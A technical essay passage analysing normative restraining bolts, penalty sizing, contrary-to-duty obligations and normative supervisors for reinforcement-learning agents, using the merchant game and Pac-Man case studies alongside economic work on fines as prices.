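This rule has a gap when an agent breaks a maintenance duty on the same step that triggers it. Suppose the merchant enters the closed part away from the path. The automaton was in its initial state before this step, so the rule returns the automaton to that state. The merchant incurs one penalty and can then wander off the path for the rest of its visit without further penalty. The designer can close the gap by using "in the closed part" as the trigger, which is true at every step of the visit. The published case studies don't include a maintenance norm,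 so they could not have revealed the problem.

Resetting also changes the meaning of the penalty. The original bolt penalises the merchant when a formula is true, and "eventually at danger" stays true after the first violation, whatever the merchant does later. With the reset, the bolt penalises each new violation instead. The older proof that an optimal policy for the product is also optimal for the original history-dependent rewards therefore doesn't apply directly. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by building the reset into the definition of the product and analysing that product itself. Q-learning still works, because the penalty depends only on the product's current state and the action.

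### The pacifist merchant

To test the method on a CTD obligation, Neufeld and colleagues gave norm 1 a penalty of 5 points and norm 2 a penalty of 120, values they found by trial and error. The penalties apply at every step of a violation, so a merchant that takes one step to unload and another to leave the dangerous cell loses 10 points, and one that fights instead of unloading loses 130. Trying to flee also counts as not unloading, so the merchant loses 125 points for each failed attempt. Fifteen such attempts, which could bring a net gain when the bolt rewarded compliance, now lose it 1,875 points before discounting.

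The merchant trained for 5,000 games, with the game set to keep it moving towards the market, so it could not avoid the first dangerous area. After training, it unloaded its goods there, even though the game itself deducts points for unloading anywhere except at the market. It then went round the second dangerous area, even though this meant giving up extra resources. Neither compliance formula in the 2022 work could produce this behaviour.

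It is less clear how much of the detour is due to norm 1. Bandits attack in the second area too, so a merchant that enters it must hand over its goods again or lose another 120 points for fighting. Norm 2 therefore makes the area less attractive, and the 5-point penalty for norm 1 has to outweigh only the remaining gain. Neufeld and colleagues later computed the smallest penalties that produce the intended behaviour and got 2.9 for norm 1 and 67.7 for norm 2, which suggests that little of the gain was left. Removing the bandits from the second area would be a harder test, because norm 2 would never apply there and the penalty for norm 1 would have to outweigh the full value of the goods.

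The experiment also barely uses the automata. The automaton for a punctual norm has only an initial and a final state, and the reset returns it to the initial state within the same step, so it is always in the initial state when the merchant chooses an action. The pacifist bolt is equivalent to an ordinary reward function that deducts 5 points for any action in a dangerous cell and another 120 if the merchant is under attack and does anything except unload. The merchant's present state shows whether it is in danger and under attack, so the merchant doesn't need a record of its past.

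The bolt is still useful here because it gives the designer a systematic way to turn norms into penalties, and the result shows that two separate penalties can teach an agent the right order of preference. But the case study can't show whether an agent learns to use an automaton's memory of a violation, because these automata have none.

Neufeld and colleagues also tested exceptions, which they treat as rewards that offset a penalty. In their example, a merchant loses 100 points when it takes wood, but gets 100 points back if it had none. The two amounts cancel out for the first piece, and the trained merchant took exactly one.

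For each of its three sets of norms, the 2024 paper reports the result as a drawing of one route on one map. Attempts to flee always fail in this version of the game, so there is little or no randomness, and one route is enough to show what the finished policy does. It doesn't show how often training leads to that policy. The 2025 follow-up obtained the same behaviour with its computed penalties. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues used automated search to find another set of penalties for the merchant game and again arrived at the same policy, so the result doesn't depend on one particular choice of numbers. All three papers have the same first author, but the code is public, so others can check it.

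### A repair owed later

The merchant must unload during the attack itself. The 2025 paper uses the same duty, and the CTD obligation in the 2026 paper requires Pac-Man to stop for a move right after eating a ghost. These papers also include duties with later deadlines, but violations don't trigger those duties. The merchant must reach the market by sundown because it was at home, and Pac-Man must eat a ghost before scoring 100 points because the game has begun.

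*Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026), a diploma thesis at TU Wien, compares the original bolt with the normative versions and introduces a variant that allows violations when the values behind the norms justify them. Its summary lists case studies on CTD obligations, conflicting norms and conditional obligations, but doesn't mention obligations to repair a violation later. None of the three papers tests an agent that has to make up for a violation some time after committing it.

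An NRB can express such a duty if the trigger of an achievement norm is itself a violation. Suppose the merchant must not enter the closed part of the forest, and if it does, it must pay the warden before it reaches the market. The bolt then has two violation specifications:

- "eventually enter", with a penalty of 10 points
- "eventually (enter and (not pay until at market))", with a penalty of 50 points

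The table shows how the automaton for the second norm changes state, including the reset. It assumes that the merchant can do at most one of three things on each step: enter, pay or be at the market.

| Present state | Enter | Pay | At market | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (initial) | Owing, 0 | Clear, 0 | Clear, 0 | Clear, 0 |
| Owing | Owing, 0 | Clear, 0 | Clear, −50 | Owing, 0 |

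If the merchant loses 20 points by paying the warden and there is no discounting, it loses 30 points in total for a single entry if it pays and 60 if it doesn't, the same as under the reward machine for the three-step debt. But here the designer writes two formulas, and a standard translation turns them into automata. The automaton now has to keep a record, because it stays in the "owing" state long after the merchant has left the closed part.

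An experiment on this norm should use a map with two routes to the warden, one through the closed part and one around it, and force the merchant to take each route in some games. If the merchant had to pass through the closed part in every game, it could learn to pay the warden every time, and its behaviour would look like repair. With both routes in use, it would arrive in the same cell with the same goods, sometimes in debt and sometimes not. If it paid only when it was in debt, it would have learned to use the automaton's record.

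The delay also affects whether the penalty works. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9 again, and suppose the merchant reaches the market ten steps after entering the closed part. If it meets the warden four steps after entering, the penalty is six steps away and is worth $50 \times 0.9^6$, or 26.6 points. Paying costs 20 points, so the merchant pays. If it meets the warden only one step after entering, the penalty is worth 19.4 points, so the merchant does better to keep its money and accept the penalty at the market. The designer would have to raise the penalty above 51.6 points to make the merchant pay in the second case.

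## How large must the penalties be, and when does a penalty become a price?

Leaving discounting aside for now, the penalties have to be large enough to outweigh what the merchant gains by breaking a norm. Suppose the merchant can go round a dangerous area, but earns $g$ more points if it goes through and fights off the bandits. Unloading for the bandits instead costs it $c$ points. The bolt deducts $r_1$ for entering the area and $r_2$ for fighting. Compared with going round, the merchant's three courses are worth:

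$$\text{stay out: } 0 \qquad \text{enter and unload: } g - r_1 - c \qquad \text{enter and fight: } g - r_1 - r_2$$

Once the merchant is inside, it has lost $r_1$ whatever it does next, so it unloads if $r_2 > c$. Before entering, it expects to lose $r_1$ plus the smaller of $c$ and $r_2$. It therefore stays out if

$$r_1 + \min(c, r_2) > g$$

Here are the results for $g = 100$ and $c = 60$:

| $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Enter and unload | Enter and fight | What the merchant does |
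|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 60 | Enters and fights |
| 10 | 70 | 30 | 20 | Enters and unloads |
| 10 | 1,000 | 30 | −910 | Enters and unloads |
| 50 | 70 | −10 | −20 | Stays out |
| 80 | 30 | −40 | −10 | Stays out, but would fight if it were inside |

Raising the penalty for fighting from 70 to 1,000 doesn't keep the merchant out of the area, because it can always unload instead and lose 60. In the bottom row, the merchant will fight if it slips into the area by chance, because $r_2$ is too small. It normally breaks no norm, so a designer who only watches it at work won't notice the problem.

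The number of points a merchant loses by unloading, $c$, also changes during a game. A merchant with nothing to unload has $c = 0$, so $r_1$ alone must exceed 100 points. If bandits attack only with probability $p$, the merchant stays out when $r_1 + p \min(c, r_2) > g$. With $p = 0.5$, $r_1$ must exceed 70.

### Computing penalties from a ranking

A designer rarely knows $g$ and $c$, so designers of the first normative restraining bolts had to set penalties by trial and error. In their 2025 paper, Neufeld and colleagues replace this with the ordered normative restraining bolt (ONRB), in which the designer supplies the violation specifications and a ranking of the norms, and an algorithm computes the penalties.

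The method treats each norm as a separate objective, so a policy's value becomes a list of numbers instead of a single total. Each norm has an entry that counts its violations as negative points, and the last entry is the task reward. For the merchant above, the lists are:

- Stay out: $(0, 0, 0)$
- Enter and unload: $(-1, 0, 40)$
- Enter and fight: $(-1, -1, 100)$

Multiplying the entries by $r_1$, $r_2$ and 1 and adding the results gives the totals in the table. The earlier bolt is therefore one way to combine these objectives, with the penalties as weights.

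The ranking defines the policy that the merchant should learn, which Neufeld and colleagues call a prioritised compliance policy. Let $V_i^{\pi}(s)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ for the norm in rank $i$, starting from state $s$. This is minus the number of violations to expect, with later ones discounted. Starting with the set $\Pi_1$ of all policies, the definition narrows the set one norm at a time:

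$$\Pi_{i+1} = \left\{ \pi \in \Pi_i : V_i^{\pi}(s) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_i} V_i^{\pi'}(s) \text{ for every state } s \right\}$$

Task reward matters only for choosing among the policies left at the end. Gasparini and colleagues wanted this strict kind of priority for their harbour patrol. But the merchant here still learns from ordinary numerical penalties, so those penalties must be large enough to produce the same choices.

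To find them, the algorithm first identifies which other policies the merchant might prefer. It uses convex hull value iteration (CHVI), which Leon Barrett and Srini Narayanan published in 2008. Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state, its best value, which it computes by repeatedly looking one step ahead. CHVI instead stores a set of lists for each state. On each pass, it takes the lists for the possible next states, scales them by probability and discount, sums them, and adds the immediate rewards. It then merges the sets for the different actions and keeps only the lists that are best under some choice of weights. For example, it would drop $(-1, 0, 20)$ because $(-1, 0, 40)$ is better whatever the penalties are.

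The algorithm then picks out the list that belongs to the prioritised compliance policy $\pi^*$. Finally, it solves a linear program, which finds the smallest penalties that make $\pi^*$ better than every rival:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{minimise } \; & r_1 + \dots + r_N \\ \text{subject to } \; & \vec{w} \cdot \vec{V}^{\pi^*}(s) \geq \vec{w} \cdot \vec{V}^{\pi}(s) + \epsilon \quad \text{for every rival } \pi \text{ and state } s \\ & r_i > 0 \end{aligned}$$

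Here $\vec{w} = (r_1, \dots, r_N, 1)$ and $\epsilon$ is a small margin. In the example, the start state requires $r_1 > 40$ and $r_1 + r_2 > 100$, and the state inside the dangerous area requires $r_2 > 60$. The smallest penalties are therefore just above 40 for entering and just above 60 for fighting. In general, when $g$ is larger than $c$, they are just above $r_1 = g - c$ and $r_2 = c$.

Neufeld and colleagues shorten the program by keeping only the constraints for states in which a game can start. Their maps have one start state, so this saves a great deal of work. For contrary-to-duty (CTD) obligations, however, the shortcut can remove a necessary constraint, such as $r_2 > 60$ here. Without it, penalties of 99 for entering and just over 1 for fighting are as small in total as 40 and 60. The merchant would stay out under either pair, but with 99 and 1 it would fight if it were ever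 inside. The shortcut is safe when the compliant policy can lead into the violation, either by chance or because the map forces it to, since the values at the start then depend on what the merchant does inside. The published CTD case meets this condition because every route crosses the first dangerous area.

### What the computation costs

In the worst case, CHVI has to track one policy for every way of assigning actions to states. With four actions and 20 states, that is $4^{20}$, or about a trillion policies. Adding a two-state automaton doubles the number of states and raises the bound to $4^{40}$, or about a trillion trillion. The number is far lower in real games, and the algorithm can skip combinations of states that the merchant can't reach.

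The largest of the three published cases took about 2.5 hours on one core of a server processor, with less than 256 GB of memory. It has two norms, one of them a deadline, on a small map. Neufeld and colleagues describe the computations for their other two cases, including the CTD obligation, as fairly trivial, and ran them on a machine with 16 GB. Those cases use only punctual norms, whose automata store nothing between steps. A duty to repair damage later needs an automaton that records that a repair is still due, so the computing time and memory it needs would probably be closer to those of the deadline case.

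Like ordinary value iteration, CHVI also needs to know the probability of each outcome. The merchant still learns by Q-learning without a model, but whoever sets its penalties must have one. In computing the penalties, the algorithm also computes the value of the policy that the merchant is about to learn. On a map where this is feasible, a planner could use that policy directly. The case studies are therefore more useful for finding out how large penalties need to be than as a method for environments that nobody has modelled.

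### What the theorems guarantee

The 2025 paper proves four theorems, two of them about norms that don't conflict. A maximally compliant policy has the lowest possible discounted count of violations for every norm at once, from every state. Such a policy exists if every state has at least one action that is best for all the norms. When norms conflict, a prioritised compliance policy exists for any ranking without ties. The last theorem connects this to learning by showing that any policy that is optimal under the computed penalties is a prioritised compliance policy.

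These results are about optimal policies. They don't bound how many norms the merchant breaks during training, or show how close its policy is to optimal after 5,000 games.

Because violations are discounted, an agent can also lower its count by delaying them. With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation now counts as 1, while two violations seven steps from now count as $2 \times 0.9^7$, or about 0.96. A policy that commits two violations later therefore ranks above one that commits a single violation now. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a plain-language summary by the same researchers, states that norms "will be violated as little as possible", but this holds for the discounted count, not necessarily for the number of violations. A merchant that can't avoid a dangerous area likewise lowers its count by entering later. Under the danger norm alone, the merchant in the paper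 circled near its home until the game timed out.

Neufeld and colleagues get the merchant to move by adding a higher-ranked norm, which requires it to reach the market before sunset. It must still avoid dangerous areas as far as that norm allows. After 10,000 training games, the merchant crossed the first dangerous area but went around the second, giving up the extra resources there. The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for being in danger.

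The more important norm thus has the smaller penalty. The merchant already earns task reward for selling goods at the market, so a small penalty is enough to get it there. Staying out of the second area means giving up profit, so that norm needs a larger penalty. A minimal penalty measures how tempting a violation is, given everything else the merchant stands to gain or lose, not how serious it is. The penalties also depend on the rewards used. If the market paid much less, 15.5 points might no longer be enough to bring the merchant through danger, even though the designer's ranking had not changed.

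### Why is the penalty for danger only 2.9?

In the contrary-to-duty case, the computed penalties were 2.9 for being in danger and 67.7 for not unloading. Neufeld and colleagues note that the ranking does not matter here. The merchant never has to choose between the norms, because it can minimize violations of both by unloading in the first area and avoiding the second.

A small change to the game would make the ranking matter. If unloading kept the merchant in danger one step longer than fighting, obeying the CTD obligation would add a violation of the primary norm. The merchant would then fight if the designer ranked the primary norm first.

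The duty to unload already makes the second area less attractive, and we can estimate by how much from the inequalities. If the smallest penalties are $r_2 = c$ and $r_1 = g - c$, then the second area is worth about 70.6 points and unloading loses about 67.7 of them, so the danger penalty has to cover only the remaining 2.9. These figures are inferred from a simplified model, since the paper doesn't report $g$ or $c$. The model ignores discounting, applies each penalty only once, and assumes that unloading loses the same number of points in both areas, although a merchant that has just unloaded has less to lose.

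The sunset case gives some support to this reading. The merchant may fight there without penalty, so bandits deter it less, and the penalty for being in danger has to be 57.5, about twenty times the 2.9. But the merchant in the sunset case also has a deadline and is free to wait at home, and a larger danger penalty may be needed to make waiting worthwhile. The 2.9 may instead be low because the second area is not worth much more than the way round.

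Recomputing the penalties without the bandits in the second area would show why the merchant stays out of that area. The penalty for danger should rise steeply if having to unload keeps the merchant out, and stay near 2.9 if the area offers little reward.

Penalty size matters in practice because ONRBs let a designer switch norms off after training. The merchant learns a separate Q-table for each norm, so the designer can exclude a norm from the next decision by setting its weight to zero. In the third case study, a ban on taking wood carries a penalty of 88.1. After 15 steps, a permission to take a first piece takes effect and gives back the same 88.1 points. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second once it had permission, and obeyed the ban after that.

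But suppose the designer switches off the duty to unload and leaves the penalty for danger at 2.9. If the inference is right, the merchant will now fight its way through the second area, because suspending one norm has left the penalty for breaking another too small to deter it. Neufeld and colleagues note that the designer may have to solve the linear program again after such a change. The slow CHVI step doesn't need repeating. Another problem is that the Q-tables forecast what happens if the merchant goes on acting as it did in training. Dropping a norm changes the merchant's next choice at once, but the forecasts behind that choice are still based on the old behaviour.

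### Fines as prices

Under any finite penalty, the merchant will break the norm if the gain is large enough. This makes the penalty look like a price, which one pays to do what is allowed, rather than a sanction, which follows from doing what is forbidden. The legal scholar Robert Cooter examined the difference in his 1984 article *Prices and Sanctions*. According to Living Economics' summary, also titled *Prices and Sanctions*, a person's costs jump on entering the forbidden zone, whereas a price involves no such jump. Most people therefore obey a reasonable standard backed by a reasonable sanction, and choosing the right standard matters more than setting the exact penalty. Some people, however, treat sanctions as prices and discount them by the chance of being caught.

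The merchant's penalties have this jump. If its possible gains from entering dangerous areas are 20, 40 and 90 points, a penalty of either 100 or 200 keeps it out of all of them, so an error in setting the penalty does no harm. The linear program loses this advantage because it computes the smallest penalties that work, which leaves only a thin margin. A penalty of 2.9 may fail if the ore behind the bandits is worth five points more than the designer thought.

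When norms don't conflict, the designer can restore the margin by raising any or all of the penalties, since the intended policy already has the fewest violations of each norm. When norms conflict, only the penalty for the top norm is always safe to raise. If the designer in the sunset case doubled the penalty for danger but left the other penalty at 15.5, the merchant might go back to circling its home.

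The best-known experiment on fines as prices involved parents instead of drivers or merchants. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa over 20 weeks. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with the children. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. In the fifth week, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels per child for arriving ten or more minutes late. This was a small amount beside the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17. Averaging the published figures for each centre gives these numbers of late arrivals per week:

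| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, fine in force | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, fine removed | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and didn't come down when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say their data don't show which is right. Parents may have feared some unstated consequence, such as losing their child's place, and learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen. Or they may have thought of the teacher's patience as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, and then started to see it as a service with a price. The researchers also accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

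Rubinstein (2005), in *Discussion of 'Behavioral Economics'*, found the result hard to believe and looked into how the researchers had collected the data. In the passages Econlib quotes, he objects that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk with the teachers.

*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the design in ten centres over 18 weeks and recorded each family's lateness. The managers agreed to let Rubinstein telephone them. Lateness rose again under the fine, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. The families that had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness the most. The replication answers part of the criticism, but the same two researchers ran both studies, with a similar small fine in the same kind of centre.

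Little of this carries over directly to the merchant. It feels no guilt that a penalty could remove, and it learns the consequences of its actions from its rewards instead of guessing them from a notice. A new penalty lowers the value of every course of action that includes the violation and doesn't change the value of the others, so it can't make a fully trained merchant commit that violation more often. It can only increase violations of other norms, for instance if the merchant arrives late because it avoids danger.

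A closer comparison is with people who don't care about a norm for its own sake. *Three Effects of Social Norms on Law* (Cooter, 2000) describes a person who has internalised a norm as willing to give something up to obey it. In one illustration, about 80 per cent of citizens would put up with some unpleasantness to clean up after their dogs. The other 20 per cent do so only if they gain by it, for example by avoiding other people's disapproval.

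One could put the merchant among the 20 per cent, since it obeys only when that brings the higher score. One could equally say that it has internalised the norm and will give up $r_1$ points to obey it, since the penalty is part of the score it tries to maximise. The arithmetic is the same either way, and the merchant's behaviour depends on whether $r_1$ is larger than any gain it will meet from breaking the norm.

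#### Penalties that match the harm

Sometimes a designer wants a penalty to work as a price. If interest on a late invoice makes up for the delay, there is no reason to prevent late payment altogether. The penalty should then depend on the harm the violation causes, not on how tempting it is. In another of Cooter's examples, a court orders a business to pay 100 dollars for harm it has caused, and a customer boycott then costs the business another 25. It is unclear whether the boycott should count toward the penalty, in which case the court should have foreseen it and ordered only 75.

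A merchant that must also repair its violation loses $c$ points on top of $r_1$. If entering the closed part of the forest does harm worth $h$ points, setting $r_1 + c = h$ makes the merchant enter only when it gains more than the harm. For a norm that it should break only when it has no choice, such as norm 1, the designer needs $r_1 + c > g$ for every gain $g$ on the map. An ONRB is always meant to prevent avoidable violations, because it ranks every norm above the task. It therefore cannot be set to allow a violation in exchange for a penalty.

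### When repairing a violation pays

Returning some of the penalty after a repair can turn the repair into a licence to violate. Take the merchant that loses 10 points for entering the closed part of the forest and can make amends by paying the warden 20. If the designer gives back $f$ points on payment, one round of entering and paying is worth

$$g - r_1 - c + f$$

Even if the closed part contains nothing of value, so that $g = 0$, the merchant profits whenever $f > r_1 + c$. With a refund of 35 points, it gains 5 points each time. In a game of 200 steps, it could enter and pay 100 times and finish with 500 points without ever visiting the market. If entering also gains the merchant $g = 15$ points, the refund can be smaller, and anything above 15 points is profitable.

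Returning exactly the 10-point penalty prevents this loop when payment costs 20. When the repair is free, as with an apology, any refund worth more than the penalty at the time of entry makes offending profitable, and discounting makes the right amount hard to set. Suppose the merchant usually apologises four steps after entering. At a discount factor of 0.9, a refund of 10 points is then worth only 6.6 at entry. To cancel the penalty completely, the designer would have to return 15.2 points. But a merchant that apologises after one step would receive the same 15.2, worth 13.7 at entry, and gain 3.7 points each time.

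A reward for meeting the CTD obligation can create the same loop as a refund. According to Robohub's summary, the original restraining bolt can model a CTD obligation by giving one reward for the primary obligation and another for the CTD obligation. If the formula for the second reward can become true only after a violation, as with "has entered and then paid", the merchant must break the norm to collect it. The second reward is safe only while it and the merchant's gains inside total less than everything the merchant loses by entering and paying.

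The simplest remedy is to give no refunds, so that the merchant loses the 10 points for entering even if it pays. A designer who wants refunds can check a reward machine for profitable loops. For each cycle of states, the designer adds up the rewards and the most the merchant can gain along the way, then subtracts the smallest possible loss from the repair. If any total is above zero, the merchant has a reason to repeat that cycle.

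A priority order also protects against such loops. If the refund counts as task reward and the ban on entering ranks above the task, no refund can make entering part of a prioritised compliance policy. The linear program would raise the penalty for entering until the loop no longer produced a net gain. This would also defeat the purpose of the refund, because under the priority order a later payment cannot make up for a violation.

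### Penalties that come too late

Discounting can also make a late penalty too small to matter, as it did for the merchant that met the warden long before reaching the market. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 120 points due in 15 steps has a present value of $120 \times 0.9^{15}$, or about 25 points. A merchant with a single chance to make a repair that lowers its reward by 60 points will take it only if the deadline is at most six steps away.

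For a chance that comes $d$ steps before the penalty, the condition $r_2 > c$ becomes $r_2 \gamma^d > c$. The smallest penalty that works for a repair costing 60 points therefore depends heavily on the discount factor:

| Steps until the penalty | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 61 |
| 15 | 291 | 70 |
| 50 | 11,642 | 99 |

If the merchant can make the repair at any time before the deadline, it always waits until the last moment. It gains by waiting because a later payment counts for less, but one step before the deadline the penalty of 120 has a discounted value of 108, which is enough to make the merchant pay. This delay may be harmless when the repair is a fine, but a merchant that has started a fire should not wait 14 steps before reporting it.

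A long repair deadline also weakens the primary norm by making it more attractive to break. In the opening example, a merchant that had to give up 60 points immediately would stay out if $r_1$ was above 40. If it gains its 100 points on entering and can delay the 60-point repair for 15 steps, the repair counts as only about 12 points when it decides whether to enter, so $r_1$ has to be above 88 to keep it out.

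An ONRB automatically corrects for part of this because its lists of values already include discounting. If the merchant cannot make a repair until 15 steps later, the linear program would return a penalty of about 291 instead of 60. As before, either the program must include constraints for the states in which the merchant is in debt, or the compliant policy must sometimes reach those states.

A designer can also let the debt grow. If the amount due rises by a factor of $1/0.9$ at each step, a debt of 120 points becomes 583 after 15 steps, but its discounted value at the time of the violation stays at 120. Alternatively, the machine can take a deposit of 120 points as soon as the merchant enters, on top of the 10 for entering, and return it when the merchant makes the repair. The merchant then gains $120 - 60 = 60$ points by repairing, however distant the deadline is, so it has a reason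 to repair at the first opportunity.

A deposit is refunded when the agent makes the repair, but the agent does not profit here, because entering and repairing one step later is worth $-130 + 0.9 \times 60 = -76$ points. However, the machine needs enough memory to match each deposit to its repair.

The most direct solution is not to discount debts. With $\gamma = 1$ for the whole game, a penalty of 120 points is worth 120 however far away it is, and the theorems' discounted count becomes the expected number of violations. The game must then eventually end, since the totals could otherwise grow without limit. The merchant also loses its reason to hurry, so the designer may have to add a deadline for reaching the market or a small penalty for each step.

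Because ONRBs keep a separate Q-table for each norm, one could instead leave norm penalties undiscounted and keep $\gamma = 0.9$ for the task. But the proofs in the 2025 paper assume a single discount factor, and mixing two can make the merchant change its plan partway. When a sale is 20 steps away, its discounted value is small compared with an undiscounted penalty of 50, so the merchant plans to avoid the dangerous area. As it gets closer, the sale's discounted value rises while the penalty stays the same, and it may go through the area after all.

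## What does a normative supervisor do when every action breaks a norm?

A penalty works only if it is large enough, and comes soon enough, to outweigh what the agent gains by breaking the norm. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues avoid this problem with a normative supervisor, a separate program they first described in 2021. At each step, the supervisor receives the current state and a list of available actions, works out which actions comply with the norms, and passes only those to the agent, which takes the one with the highest Q-value. Training doesn't involve the norms, so a designer can change them without retraining the agent.

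### Rules that can be overridden

The supervisor needs a logic in which rules can have exceptions and can conflict. It uses defeasible deontic logic, which has three kinds of rule:

- A strict rule (→) always holds. For example, a sparrow is a bird.
- A defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless something overrides it. For example, birds fly.
- A defeater (⇝) blocks a defeasible rule but establishes nothing itself. A defeater about penguins stops us from concluding that a penguin flies, without proving that it doesn't.

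The designer can also rank rules, so that the stronger one wins a conflict. To prove $p$ defeasibly, one must find a rule for $p$ whose conditions hold and show, for every rule that supports $\neg p$, either that its conditions fail or that a stronger rule for $p$ beats it. SPINdle, an automated theorem prover, does these proofs in time that grows linearly with the size of the rule set. It also reports which statements it could not prove.

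Rules marked $C$ produce facts and rules marked $O$ produce obligations. The merchant's three pacifist norms become:

$$\Rightarrow_O \neg danger \qquad\quad danger,\, attacked \Rightarrow_O negotiate \qquad\quad attacked,\, unload \to_C negotiate$$

The rule against danger has no conditions, so it always applies. When bandits attack the merchant in a dangerous area, the prover derives both an obligation not to be in danger and an obligation to negotiate. The merchant is in danger and ought not to be, but this isn't a contradiction in the logic. The contrary-to-duty (CTD) obligation therefore needs no special treatment and applies as soon as its conditions are true.

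The logic also avoids the paradox of the gentle murder, because an obligation to do something doesn't create an obligation to do everything that it implies. The rule that gentle murder counts as murder lets the logic conclude only that someone who murders gently has murdered, not that they ought to murder.

### Choosing the lesser evil

Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on Pac-Man, in which the player eats food pellets in a maze where two ghosts wander at random. Eating a power pellet makes the ghosts temporarily scared, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. A "vegan" norm forbids this. Pac-Man's only actions are stopping and moving in one of four directions, so further rules have to specify which actions count as eating a ghost. For example, if a scared ghost could reach the cell to the north, moving north counts as eating it, even though the ghost may go elsewhere.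 The supervisor thus treats any move that could lead to eating a ghost as a violation.

The supervisor removes every action that the prover shows to be forbidden. If none remain, it runs a second routine, called LesserEvil. For each action, this routine adds the assumption that the action is obligatory, which defeats any norm that forbids it, and runs the prover again. The action's score is the number of norms the prover applied minus the number defeated. The supervisor passes the highest-scoring actions to the agent, which chooses among them by Q-value. The routine is based on the principle of preferring the norm that conflicts with the fewest others, which comes from the seventh-century Indian philosopher Kumārila's discussion of conflicts among the commands of the Vedas.

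Without the supervisor, the trained agent ate an average of 0.87 blue and 0.87 orange ghosts per game. With it, the averages over 1,000 games fell to 0.023 and 0.020. The average score dropped from 1,608 to 1,210 because the agent rarely earned points for ghosts, but it still won about 91 per cent of its games. The prover took about 1 millisecond per step, and LesserEvil took about 46 milliseconds on the rare occasions when the supervisor called it.

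According to the supervisor's log, the remaining violations occurred in normative deadlock. In nearly all of them, Pac-Man was in a corridor with a scared ghost on either side. The one exception in 2,000 games was a dead end with a ghost at the exit. Neufeld and colleagues proved that no other deadlocks are possible in this game. Two ghosts can block at most two directions, so Pac-Man always has a permitted move when three or more directions are open.

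They also tried a CTD obligation that requires Pac-Man to stand still if it eats a ghost. In one deadlock from the log, one scared ghost was directly to the east and another was around the corner to the northwest. Moving east or west would break both norms, while stopping would break only the vegan one, so the supervisor recommended stopping. This example shows that LesserEvil can take a CTD obligation into account, but it covers only one state, and they don't report how often Pac-Man obeyed the obligation over many games.

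### Bringing the norms into training

The supervisor can't help the agent avoid a deadlock several steps ahead, because it only checks the next action. Extra norms can help, but they can also hurt the agent's performance. In one test, Neufeld and colleagues forbade Pac-Man from entering the cells with power pellets, so that the ghosts would never become scared. Pac-Man ate no ghosts but won only 13.9 per cent of its games, partly because the agent had learned its policy without the supervisor. The policy kept ranking a move into a blocked cell first, and the next-best action was sometimes to stop, so Pac-Man could stand in place until a ghost caught it.

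Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, therefore uses the supervisor during training. In norm-guided reinforcement learning, the agent learns one set of Q-values for its task and another for its norms. The norm reward is:

$$R_N(s,a) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if action } a \text{ breaks the norms in state } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In one version, the agent takes the action with the highest task value among those with the highest norm value. The size of the penalty makes no difference, because replacing −1 with −100 multiplies every norm value by 100 without changing their order, and no amount of task reward can outweigh the norm values. Another version adds the two values, so it still needs a suitable weight for the norms.

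Neufeld tested both versions on a small Pac-Man maze of five cells by three, with one ghost. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000. Both versions learned the same policy, so they share the last two rows of this table:

| Trained on the norms | Supervisor active in play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| No | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
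| Yes | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Yes | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Adding the supervisor to an agent that had trained without norms stopped it from eating ghosts but made it play badly. Training the agent on the norms fixed its play, but it still ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games. Most of these violations were avoidable, since they disappeared when the supervisor blocked forbidden actions. With the best combination of training and supervision, Pac-Man ate only one ghost, by accident, when he ran into it just as he reached the power pellet.

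Giving the norms strict priority can also stop the agent from doing its task. In a larger maze, where values were estimated from a few features instead of stored in a table, the agent with strict priority never left its starting position, because no ghost could make it break a norm there.

#### Why the merchant still fought

Norm-guided learning gives the same penalty for breaking one norm as for breaking two, so it can't teach a CTD obligation. Neufeld illustrates this with two norms, $O(a)$ and $O(b \mid \neg a)$. The agent ought to do $a$ and, failing that, ought to do $b$. If it can only do $b$ or $c$, it should do $b$.

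The supervisor has a strict rule that the agent can do only one thing at a time, so an obligation to do $a$ forbids every other action. The prover therefore derives that $b$ and $c$ are both forbidden. Because this follows from a strict rule, it also overrides the CTD obligation to do $b$. Both actions receive −1, and the agent picks the one that earns more.

The merchant did the same when Neufeld trained it this way for the 2024 article. It took the right route, through the first dangerous area and around the second, but fought the bandits instead of unloading. Fighting and unloading had the same norm value, and fighting let it keep its goods.

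### Counting the violations

The 2024 article changes the supervisor's definition of a violation. Previously, an action was a violation if the prover could prove that it was forbidden. Now there is a violation whenever the prover can prove that something is obligatory but can't prove that it is the case. The prover now also receives the agent's chosen action as a fact, and the rule that the agent does only one thing at a time applies only to facts. So doing $b$ means not doing $a$, but an obligation to do $a$ no longer forbids $b$.

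The supervisor can now count the violations for each action in the example:

| Action | Obligation to do $a$ | Obligation to do $b$ | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ | Violated | Fulfilled | 1 |
| $c$ | Violated | Violated | 2 |

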